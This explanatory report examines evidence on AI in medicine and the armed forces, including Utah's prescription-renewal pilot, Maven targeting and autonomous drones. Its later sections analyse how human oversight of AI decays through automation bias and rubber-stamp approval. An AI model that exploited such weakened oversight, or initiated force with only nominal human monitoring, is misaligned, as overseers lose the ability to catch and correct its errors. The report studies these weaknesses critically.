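Note-taking software is mostly expected to save doctors time and make their work easier. Many doctors say it reduces paperwork and burnout, according to Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, 70% of physicians saw AI as a way to automate tasks that contribute to burnout, but 88% were concerned about losing skills (Pennic, 2026, *81% of Doctors Now Use AI, But Who Owns the Liability?*).

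Relief for doctors is valuable even if patients don't benefit directly, because less exhausted doctors may stay in the job longer. But these opinions, like the teachers' estimates, do not measure the time saved. A doctor may enjoy looking at the patient instead of the keyboard but still spend the evening correcting draft notes. Researchers would need a randomised trial that used computer logs to compare time spent on records, including after hours, and checked a sample of notes against recordings.

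They would also need to look at bills. Straight Arrow News reports that insurers and regulators worry that the software inflates charges by recording more diagnoses and more complex care. Some of the extra diagnoses may be real illnesses that busy doctors used to leave out, so a rise in billing alone is not enough to tell whether records are better or exaggerated.

### Chatbots that outscore doctors

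In the diagnostic trial with 50 doctors, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on the written cases, compared with 76% for doctors who could consult it. The trial was small, and the confidence interval for GPT-4's effect on doctors' scores ran from 4 points worse to 8 points better, so it may still help them modestly. The researchers suggested that doctors might have written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct advice, but did not test these explanations.

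Models released since GPT-4, which dates from 2023, have done well on more varied tests. Tanner describes a Harvard-led study from 2026 in which OpenAI's o1-preview matched or outperformed well-trained physicians in emergency-room triage scenarios, in recommending tests and in managing cases. OpenAI released the model in September 2024, so the result may understate what current models can do.

The study is good evidence that a language model can reason well about a case that someone has put into words. On a ward, a doctor or nurse first has to notice that a patient is breathing too fast, ask about a drug the patient forgot to mention and decide which details to write down. Staff must then decide whether to follow the model's advice, and the GPT-4 trial showed that a good model does not automatically improve its user's decisions. Tests also cost money and can cause harm, so a model that orders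 more of them might catch more disease and still leave patients worse off. To learn whether a model helps patients, researchers would need to introduce it on some wards and not others, then compare missed diagnoses, unnecessary tests and deaths.

### A warning system that spread before independent testing

Hundreds of hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone evaluated it independently, according to Sánchez. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, had offered the model to hospitals that used its software. Researchers who later tested it on 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false.

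At these rates, about 66 of every 1,000 hospital stays involved sepsis. The model flagged about 22 of them and missed 44, while raising false alerts for about 159 other patients. Its area under the curve, a standard measure of how well a model separates two groups, was 0.63. This means that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model would give the higher score to the patient with sepsis 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

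Staff could not easily tell how often the model was wrong, because they saw one alert at a time. A nurse who responds to an alert and finds the patient well cannot tell whether the model is wrong one time in ten or nine times in ten, and a missed case produces no alert to investigate. Finding the error rate requires comparing the alerts with the outcomes of thousands of patients.

A commercial program that selected patients for extra care used past medical spending as a stand-in for illness, but American health care spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The program therefore overlooked many Black patients who needed help, even though it predicted spending accurately. Researchers found the problem by auditing the records of 49,618 patients. In their simulation, replacing spending with a direct measure of illness raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7%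 to 46.5%.

Both examples are dated, and the sepsis figures describe one version of the model in one hospital network, so they don't show how accurate newer warning systems are. But Sánchez finds that researchers still seem to evaluate few systems prospectively, by following patients as hospitals use them.

### Software that renews prescriptions

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions for long-term conditions. State and federal law did not allow this, but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The software checks a patient's prescription history, asks medical questions and either recommends a renewal or refers the case to a doctor. It covers about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled substances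 and injections. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

In the first phase of Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot in Utah, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). Some early reports had said that no doctor was involved. Doctronic plans to check only 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

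Results from the first five months look reassuring. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information on the other 9%. The software referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who considered 31% of those referrals too cautious.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though, and they judged the renewals on information the software had gathered. If the software failed to ask about a symptom, the reviewer might have no reason to object. Agreement between doctor and software also does not show whether patients stayed healthier. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit.

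The main argument for the pilot is that running out of medicine harms patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that failure to take prescribed medicine is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year. Easier renewals could prevent only some of these deaths, since people also stop taking drugs because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness.

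The software may also lack information that a patient's usual doctor has. A pharmacy record shows which drugs a patient collected, but not a recent blood test, a new kidney disease or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. The Office replies that busy clinics, telehealth companies and pharmacists also often renew prescriptions without full records. It concedes that full records matter most in chronic illness, which is what the pilot covers. It still recommended encouraging patients to share their records or accept a free appointment with a clinician, rather than making either compulsory.

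In April 2026, the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension and complained that nobody had consulted it before the launch. Utah refused, saying doctors were still reviewing every decision. In May, the Office proposed changes, including removing the heart-rhythm drug flecainide from the list and asking patients on blood thinners about bleeding before each renewal. It also objected to the company's terms of service, which denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees.

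Reviewing every case makes the first phase fairly safe, but the results are weak evidence of how the system will perform once fewer cases are reviewed. Suppose the software makes one dangerous renewal in every 2,000 cases and handles 20,000 cases. A 10% random sample would catch one of the ten errors on average, and would have a 35% chance of catching none. A review done after the renewal may also come too late to prevent harm to the patient.

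Utah has since allowed AI to write first prescriptions as well as renewals. In October 2026, Nolla Health began using AI to prescribe creams and gels for acne. These drugs carry much lower risks than blood thinners. A doctor checks prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, reviews those for the next 400 afterwards and then spot-checks at least 10% each month, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that the state also approved a second renewal service and an AI system that plans pelvic-floor physiotherapy.

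In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which a company substantially changes a tool after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable diabetes drugs once the system has proved safe. Utah has begun an independent evaluation of the renewal pilot. In *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the licensing board, the State of Utah asks for the board's help in assessing about 40 further proposals.

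## AI in the armed forces: uses, spread and claimed gains

Armed forces use AI for tasks ranging from drafting emails to listing places to bomb, and they publish far less about the results than hospitals do. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, complains that the Pentagon discloses very little even about which systems it is adopting and how safe and effective they are. Most of what outsiders know comes from official documents, company statements and unnamed officials who talk to journalists, and most of it concerns the United States.

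The best-documented systems are decision-support software for choosing targets, not autonomous weapon systems.

### From sensor to strike

Military planners use the term "kill chain" for the steps from spotting a target to hitting it. Suppose a surveillance drone films a covered lorry beside a warehouse, and the lorry may be carrying a missile launcher.

1. Find: an analyst once had to watch the video. An image-recognition model can now scan it, along with satellite pictures, and mark shapes that resemble launchers. It may miss a launcher that looks unlike its training examples.
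2. Identify: software gathers what other sensors and older reports contain about the lorry and the warehouse, and a language model can summarise the material. Agreement between reports is reassuring only if they are independent. Five reports that all rely on one outdated database entry are no better than the entry.
3. Prioritise: staff rank the lorry against other possible targets by how much its loss would help the operation. Software can propose a ranking, and perhaps a suitable weapon.
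4. Approve: specialists and lawyers review the case and a commander decides. Software assembles the file and moves it from one reviewer to the next.
5. Attack: a crew launches the weapon, and its guidance system steers it to the coordinates or the object that people have chosen.
6. Assess: software compares images from before and after the strike. They may show a collapsed roof but not who was under it. If the lorry has survived, it goes back on the list.

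Decision-support software can speed up every step while leaving the fourth to a person. An autonomous weapon carries out the first five steps itself, within an area or against a class of targets that someone has set in advance.

### Maven, and targeting software in Gaza

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, now supports most of the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to attacking it. The system combines more than 150 data inputs and lets users coordinate operations, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg moved to make Maven a program of record, a status that brings stable funding. By then every US combatant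 command, or regional theatre, was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

The largest known test of Maven in war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States attacked Iran. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, published in The New Indian Express, cites a Washington Post report that staff used Maven to generate and prioritise targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, said that AI helped his staff process information but that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when.

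One of the first day's strikes destroyed a school in the town of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October and that AI's part in the strike remained unresolved. Until a reliable inquiry establishes what part AI played, the strike is poor evidence for or against Maven.

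In February 2024, the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan predicted that the US military would need five years to feel comfortable letting AI recommend the best weapon or the best order in which to attack targets (Bloomberg Law, *AI Targeting, Used in US Airstrikes, is Just The Beginning*, 2024). If the accounts from Iran are right, software was helping to rank targets only about two years later. Shanahan also warned that if such a system went horribly wrong, people would stop using it for a long time.

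Israel's targeting software in Gaza also pairs a machine's recommendation with human approval. The Israeli army has acknowledged a program called the Gospel, which proposes buildings and other sites as targets. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine described a second program, Lavender, from interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. They said it had at one point marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and some said they had spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the list and the approval records. The officers were also describing the first months of the war, so their account may not fit later practice.

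### Drones that finish the flight alone

In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio signals between drones and their pilots. A small attack drone is especially likely to lose contact as it nears its target, because it is flying low and close to enemy jammers. Some drones therefore carry software that steers them for the last part of the flight. The pilot locks on to a vehicle on the screen, and the software then tracks it from one video frame to the next and steers the drone towards it, with no further signal from the pilot.

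A person selects the target for a drone of this sort, so it is not strictly an autonomous weapon system. But once the link is lost, the pilot can no longer call off the attack. At 90 kilometres an hour, the drone takes 20 seconds to cover the last 500 metres, and a civilian car could pull up beside the target in that time.

New software could also turn the same drone into an autonomous weapon. It would search an area and attack anything its model classified as a tank, instead of following one vehicle the pilot had chosen. Someone filming the strike from the ground might not be able to tell which version was flying. Claims about how often autonomous weapons have attacked people in Ukraine are therefore hard to check, whether they come from manufacturers or from campaigners who want a ban.

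Older weapons complicate the definition further. The Patriot air-defence system, which shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, has an automatic mode that can engage incoming missiles under rules people set beforehand. Whether that makes it an autonomous weapon depends on what "select" means. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. A government can therefore deny having such weapons by choosing a definition that excludes the ones it has.

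### Maintenance, supplies and office work

Much military AI supports work such as maintenance and supply, which has little to do with the use of force. A model can use vibration, temperature and flying hours to estimate which helicopter gearboxes are likely to fail, so that mechanics can replace them in time. Similar models forecast how much fuel or ammunition a unit will need. An air force could measure the gains quite easily, for instance by using the software on half its helicopters and comparing their breakdowns and unnecessary replacements with those of the other half. A false alarm usually wastes only a spare part and a few hours' work.

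Intelligence summaries are closer to the use of force. A language model can condense hundreds of reports into a page, and an officer may act on it without reading the reports. If the model leaves out the word "unconfirmed", the commander may take a rumour as fact. To measure such errors, an army would have to compare a sample of summaries with the original reports, as a hospital can compare draft notes with recordings.

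General-purpose chatbots are also spreading through the Pentagon's offices. Its GenAI.mil project is meant to give all three million civilian and military personnel access to leading commercial models, at every level of secrecy. The number who use the tools may be lower, as the surveys of teachers showed on a smaller scale. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, mention plans to put models such as Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, on classified and unclassified networks. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that a narrower pilot, announced in October 2026, will use AI to manage classification and the handling of sensitive information. Mistakes could expose secrets if documents are marked too low, or keep information from people who need it if they are marked too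 high.

Programmers in the department also write software with AI, under rules that took effect on 8 September 2026. They must treat AI-generated code as unverified and give it the same or similar review and security testing as code written by hand. A person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical or security-critical function, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Careful review will take some of the time the AI saves, so counting lines written per day would overstate the benefit.

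### American policy in 2026

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the US armed forces to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, set out seven projects in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. Besides GenAI.mil, they include:

- Agent Network, which is to develop AI agents for managing battles and supporting decisions, from planning a campaign to carrying out the kill chain
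- Swarm Forge, in which elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI
- Open Arsenal, which is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours instead of years
- Ender's Foundry, which builds simulations of combat

Each project had six months to give its first demonstration. Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. An evaluation that took six months might therefore describe a model the Pentagon had already replaced. He told officials to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and created a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review.

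Hegseth justified the hurry by describing military AI as a race, in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people want from it. The memorandum contains no estimate of either risk. Hegseth applied the comparison to all military AI, though it may hold for a tool that schedules repairs, where mistakes do little harm, and fail for one that identifies targets.

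He also ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services within 180 days, so that suppliers could not impose narrower limits. The Brennan Center's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026) reports that Anthropic, whose AI model Claude runs on the Pentagon's classified networks, wanted a promise that the military would not use Claude in weapons that identify and fire on targets. Anthropic lost a $200 million contract because it refused to loosen its restrictions, according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*.

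In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on targeting, the official procedures US forces use to decide what to attack. It did not publish the document, but Bloomberg obtained it and reported on it in June, in an article NDTV syndicated as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a person initiates each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also suggests that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

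The forecast is hedged with "may", and the same document warns forces against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. It also holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. Still, armies train and buy equipment with their doctrine in mind, so a forecast in doctrine carries more weight than one in a speech.

The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a person is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is compatible with the doctrine, because the reply is about present systems and the chapter is about future ones. However, the Pentagon did not say in its reply which decisions count as critical or how long a person has to make one. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 argued that human approval may not be enough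 to ensure control when AI shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

In June 2026 President Trump directed the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Bloomberg reported that a presidential memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. The policy then in force required weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard does not require a person to approve each attack and is looser than the meaningful human control that many campaigners want.

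Hegseth first told Congress in April 2026 that he planned a subordinate command for autonomous warfare. On 30 September he announced something larger, a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes the timetable that the project's leaders issued on 30 November:

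| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the forces and direct the services to set up career fields for robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Consult Congress on powers to buy equipment and on other powers like those of a military service |
| 7 January 2027 | Send the president the choice of first permanent commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

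Congress must authorise a new combatant command. If it does not, the project's leaders wrote, the defense secretary can delegate the powers he already has. Creating separate career fields may prove one of the more lasting changes, because people who have built careers on drones will have reason to defend them when budgets shrink.

### China and Britain

Outsiders know less about China's military use of AI. The Chinese government wrote in a 2019 defence white paper that intelligent warfare was on the horizon, and its forces displayed a range of uncrewed aircraft and vehicles at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. The parade did not show whether units can use this equipment in combat or how autonomously it operates. American planners still cite adversaries' progress as a reason to move quickly.

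The Financial Times has reported that Britain may allow AI to choose targets in war, according to a one-line mention on the Russian news site 72news.ru. If so, British ministers are considering a change in policy, which is an earlier step than adopting a weapon.

### How well the claimed gains hold up

Supporters of military AI mainly claim that it makes forces faster, lets them handle more targets and exposes fewer soldiers to danger.

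#### Speed

The evidence for faster planning comes largely from people involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously. According to the Los Angeles Times, staff in past conflicts needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but before the attack on Iran they used Maven to do much of this work in several minutes. The sources had no obvious reason to exaggerate the software's benefits, since they also criticised how some staff relied on it. A large time saving at this stage is therefore believable, although nobody has published timings.

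Speeding up one stage of planning a strike may shorten the whole process by a much smaller proportion. Suppose planning takes 24 hours, including six to prepare the target list. Cutting those six hours to ten minutes still leaves about 18 hours of work. To save more time, the headquarters would have to hurry the other stages, including the review of each target.

The value of the time saved also depends on the target. A mobile launcher may drive away within half an hour, so a slow headquarters will miss it. A barracks does not move, so taking an extra day to check what the building is now used for usually does little harm, unless the plan depends on surprise.

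#### Scale

The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added language models, and 5,000 afterwards. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing what "process" includes, because sorting 5,000 database entries is much easier than correctly identifying 5,000 military sites.

Human review does not grow at the same rate. If checking each target took one person ten minutes, 1,000 targets would take 167 hours, which would require about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. For 5,000 targets, the headquarters would need about 104 people. If it kept only 21, each target would get about two minutes. Manson says the military's ability to verify and cross-check is quietly eroding as the process speeds up.

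The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran within the first 24 hours of the campaign, but that number also reflects how many aircraft and missiles it had in range and how much intelligence it had collected over the years. Without a comparable campaign planned by hand, nobody can say how much AI contributed to the number. The number of targets struck is also a poor measure of success, since a campaign may hit a thousand sites and still leave the enemy able to fight.

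#### Fewer soldiers exposed

AI is said to make soldiers safer because a drone can scout a street or attack a trench without anyone walking into it. That benefit is real even if AI doesn't make the drone more accurate, but remote control already provides much of it. AI adds protection when it lets a drone work despite jamming or lets one operator supervise several drones.

The enemy gains the same advantage. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, has told US forces to assume that autonomous systems will hunt them, according to *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’* (Harper, 2026). An army that adopts drones first may lose fewer soldiers for a time, then lose more once its opponent catches up. To estimate the net effect, researchers would need casualty records for similar missions with and without the systems, over a period long enough for the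 enemy to adapt. For now, the claim of a lasting reduction in casualties rests on official statements and reasoning about how drones work.

#### Accuracy

AI might also help forces avoid attacking the wrong place. The April doctrine anticipates that software will corroborate intelligence by comparing data from several platforms, and several targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automatic check against public sites such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review. This is one of the more promising proposals, because it would give staff a reason to stop and look again. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies. It has caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work. It is not known how many it missed, and a check that misses most errors could do harm if staff assumed that the targets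 it passed were correct.

### Why independent measurement is rare

Secrecy is part of the reason, and some of it is justified. If an enemy learned that a model often mistook one kind of lorry for another, it could exploit that error to hide its launchers. But secrecy also hides failures from legislators and voters, who could judge whether the error rate was acceptable without knowing such details.

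It is also harder to establish whether a strike hit the right target than whether a scan was read correctly. A hospital can follow a patient for two years and learn whether a shadow on the scan was a tumour. After an air strike, the evidence may lie under rubble in enemy-held territory, and the two sides may disagree about whether the dead were fighters. A military that never learns of its mistakes will record them as successes, and a model trained on those records may repeat them.

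The organisations that hold the data also have a stake in the results. Palantir sells Maven, and the Pentagon has committed itself to rapid adoption. In the January memorandum, Hegseth asked for measures of how quickly units deploy AI, how much they use it and how it affects their missions, and he tied future funding mainly to the last two. Use is much easier to measure than effect, so a popular but unreliable tool could score well. Outside scrutiny covers only a small part of the field. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recently surveyed officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

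Exercises could fill some of the gap. Organisers might give the staffs of two headquarters the same file of 200 imaginary sites, 20 of them clinics or schools that an old database lists as barracks. One staff would work with the software and the other without it, under the same deadline. The organisers would know which sites were mislabelled, so they could count how many of the 20 each staff approved as targets. A government could publish the totals without revealing how the software works. Organisers would need to test several pairs of staffs, because one staff might be better than the other regardless of the software.

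In a letter of 19 October 2026, the leaders of the Autonomous Warfare Command project wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems they expand and which they cut, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. They did not specify when operational testing would begin. Combat is the most realistic of the three tests, but it is also the one in which mistakes harm civilians and are hardest to discover.

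## Human oversight and why it weakens

Officials and companies often defend AI in hospitals and armed forces by saying that a person makes the final decision. In the first phase of Utah's renewal pilot, a doctor reviewed every prescription, and the Pentagon says a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The second premise of the case against rapid adoption is that such oversight weakens as people come to rely on a system. If so, oversight will be weakest where a system has worked well for years, which is also where managers see the least need to check it.

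### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of the problem is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with computer-controlled industrial plants. Engineers who thought human operators were unreliable automated whatever they could and left the operators with the tasks they could not automate, including handling rare emergencies. Automation also removed the routine work through which operators had learned how the plant behaved.

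The operator of an automatic system has to watch it and take over if it fails. Laboratory studies have found that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm helps, but somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The system may also hide a fault by compensating for it, as when a pump works harder and harder to keep a leaking tank full.

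An operator needs to know what a plant has been doing before taking it over. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. In an automated plant, an operator responding to an alarm may have to act within seconds and on very little information. The operator will also be out of practice, just when the plant probably needs unusually skilful handling.

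Companies install computers to make certain decisions faster or better than a person can, and then ask a person to make sure the decisions are right. Bainbridge thought a person could not check every decision as it was made, and could at best judge whether the results looked acceptable.

Her argument is too strong for some uses of AI, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. For example, a doctor can quickly judge whether an area marked by polyp-detection software contains a growth, but can't quickly judge whether a chatbot's diagnosis is right.

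Bainbridge suggested that operators should control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and, where a person had to check the details, to work at a speed and by methods that the person could follow. These remedies take time or money. She thought the most successful systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in. A hospital that bought software to save doctors' time would have to use some of that time for practice and checking.

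### Approving everything and controlling nothing

Complacency means watching a system less closely because it usually works, and it often goes together with automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides the mistakes automation bias causes into errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission, where a person follows the system's wrong advice. A radiologist might overlook a tumour because the software did not mark it, or order a biopsy of healthy tissue because the software marked it.

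Meaningful human control requires time, information, understanding and authority, and a person who lacks any one of them may be unable to change the outcome. Suppose an officer must approve every target that a program proposes. With 20 seconds for each, she can check whether the form is complete but not whether the building is still a barracks. More time will not help if she sees only the program's summary, because she has nothing to compare it with. Even with the original images, she may not know that the program tends to mistake water tankers for fuel lorries. And if she must explain each refusal to her commander in writing but can approve with one click, she may approve targets that she doubts. The records would show that a person had authorised every strike, although nearly all of them would have gone ahead without her.

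Her superiors could check how often she rejects proposals, but a low rate might mean either that she is inattentive or that the program is rarely wrong. To find out which, someone would have to re-examine a sample of her approvals, or add a few proposals with deliberate mistakes and see whether she noticed.

Many of these conditions depend on decisions others made before the officer began using the system. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from an American advocacy group, argues that once a weapon is in service "the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed". For instance, if the screen does not show how old a database entry is, even a careful officer cannot tell. ARI therefore wants the government to certify such systems before it awards contracts.

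A person can sometimes keep control of a machine without operating it. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the stick while a catapult launches them from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the angle of the aircraft more reliably than they can, and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. The manual tells pilots to stay out of the loop but monitor the launch closely. In Kahn's view, just putting a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security, and armed forces should rely more on testing, training and rules for use. Her example works partly because a catapult launch is much the same each time, so engineers can test the computer thoroughly, whereas conditions in a city under attack are much less regular.

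### What people do with wrong advice

Researchers can measure automation bias by giving people deliberately wrong advice. Sánchez describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and others in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested a rating for each mammogram, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

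| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got most of these cases wrong. Part of each drop reflects the loss of correct help, because radiologists working alone would also have misjudged some of the mammograms. The experiment was also artificial in that no patient's health depended on the answers, which may have made the radiologists less careful. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, but it is unclear which way this biases the result, since frequent mistakes might have put the radiologists on their guard.

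A smaller study tested errors of omission and compared the same people with and without AI. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases, including some cancers that the AI had missed. On those cases, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader found) was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI's prompts. The readers seem to have taken the absence of a prompt as a sign that there was no cancer. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study had so few readers and deliberately included a high number of AI errors.

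In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

Teaching people about AI is one possible remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, as about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. One group received suggestions without errors. For the other, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

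The doctors who received the faulty suggestions scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the rest, according to a medical newsletter by Patel. The newsletter reports a 14-point reduction, but the averages differ by 11.6 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 23 points. The trial had no comparison group without access to ChatGPT, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the benefit of good advice. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make doctors immune to bad advice, but it cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

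In the largest experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to judge whether aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each participant had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. In most rounds, the participant then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described its source as fully tested or still in training.

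People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with a recommendation. When the advice came from AI, those who knew least about AI had about a 20% chance of changing their answer, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it and that greater knowledge makes them more discerning.

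The figures support a weaker conclusion than that. The study counted a changed answer the same way whether the advice was right or wrong, so the curve measures reliance and not necessarily bias. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, and guessing would have produced 2.5, so following advice from a system described as well tested was often sensible. A separate analysis better supports the value of knowledge. Among people who had done badly in practice, those who knew more about AI were better at telling when to accept its advice.

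Horowitz (2026) suggests that automation bias may become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. Bainbridge's argument implies the opposite, since years of good performance by a machine give people less reason to stay alert. Both could be right, because an officer may learn from general experience that AI makes mistakes, yet still stop checking a program that has been correct every day for two years. These experiments are good evidence that people often miss a machine's errors, but none of them followed people through months of ordinary work, so they do not show that people miss more errors as reliance grows.

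### The Patriot accidents of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system uses radar to find incoming aircraft and missiles, and fires missiles at those it classifies as threats. In automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. In semi-automatic mode it identifies and ranks the threats, but a person has to order the launch. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

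The first was a British Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March. A Patriot battery mistook it for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. The pilot and navigator, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, both died.

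The defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the Patriot crew had been following its rules for self-defence and that no single cause was to blame. The Tornado's identification device, which should have answered a coded radio signal from the battery, had failed. The Register's *'System error' downed RAF Tornado* (2004) reports that Patriot's "wide classification criteria" also contributed, which suggests that its definition of an enemy missile was broad enough to include a friendly jet. According to the Aviation Safety Network, the inquiry also listed the crew's training, the rules for firing, airspace control and the fact that the battery was operating on its own. A second article in The Register (2004) describes inexperienced troops who relied heavily on technology but lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the Tornado.

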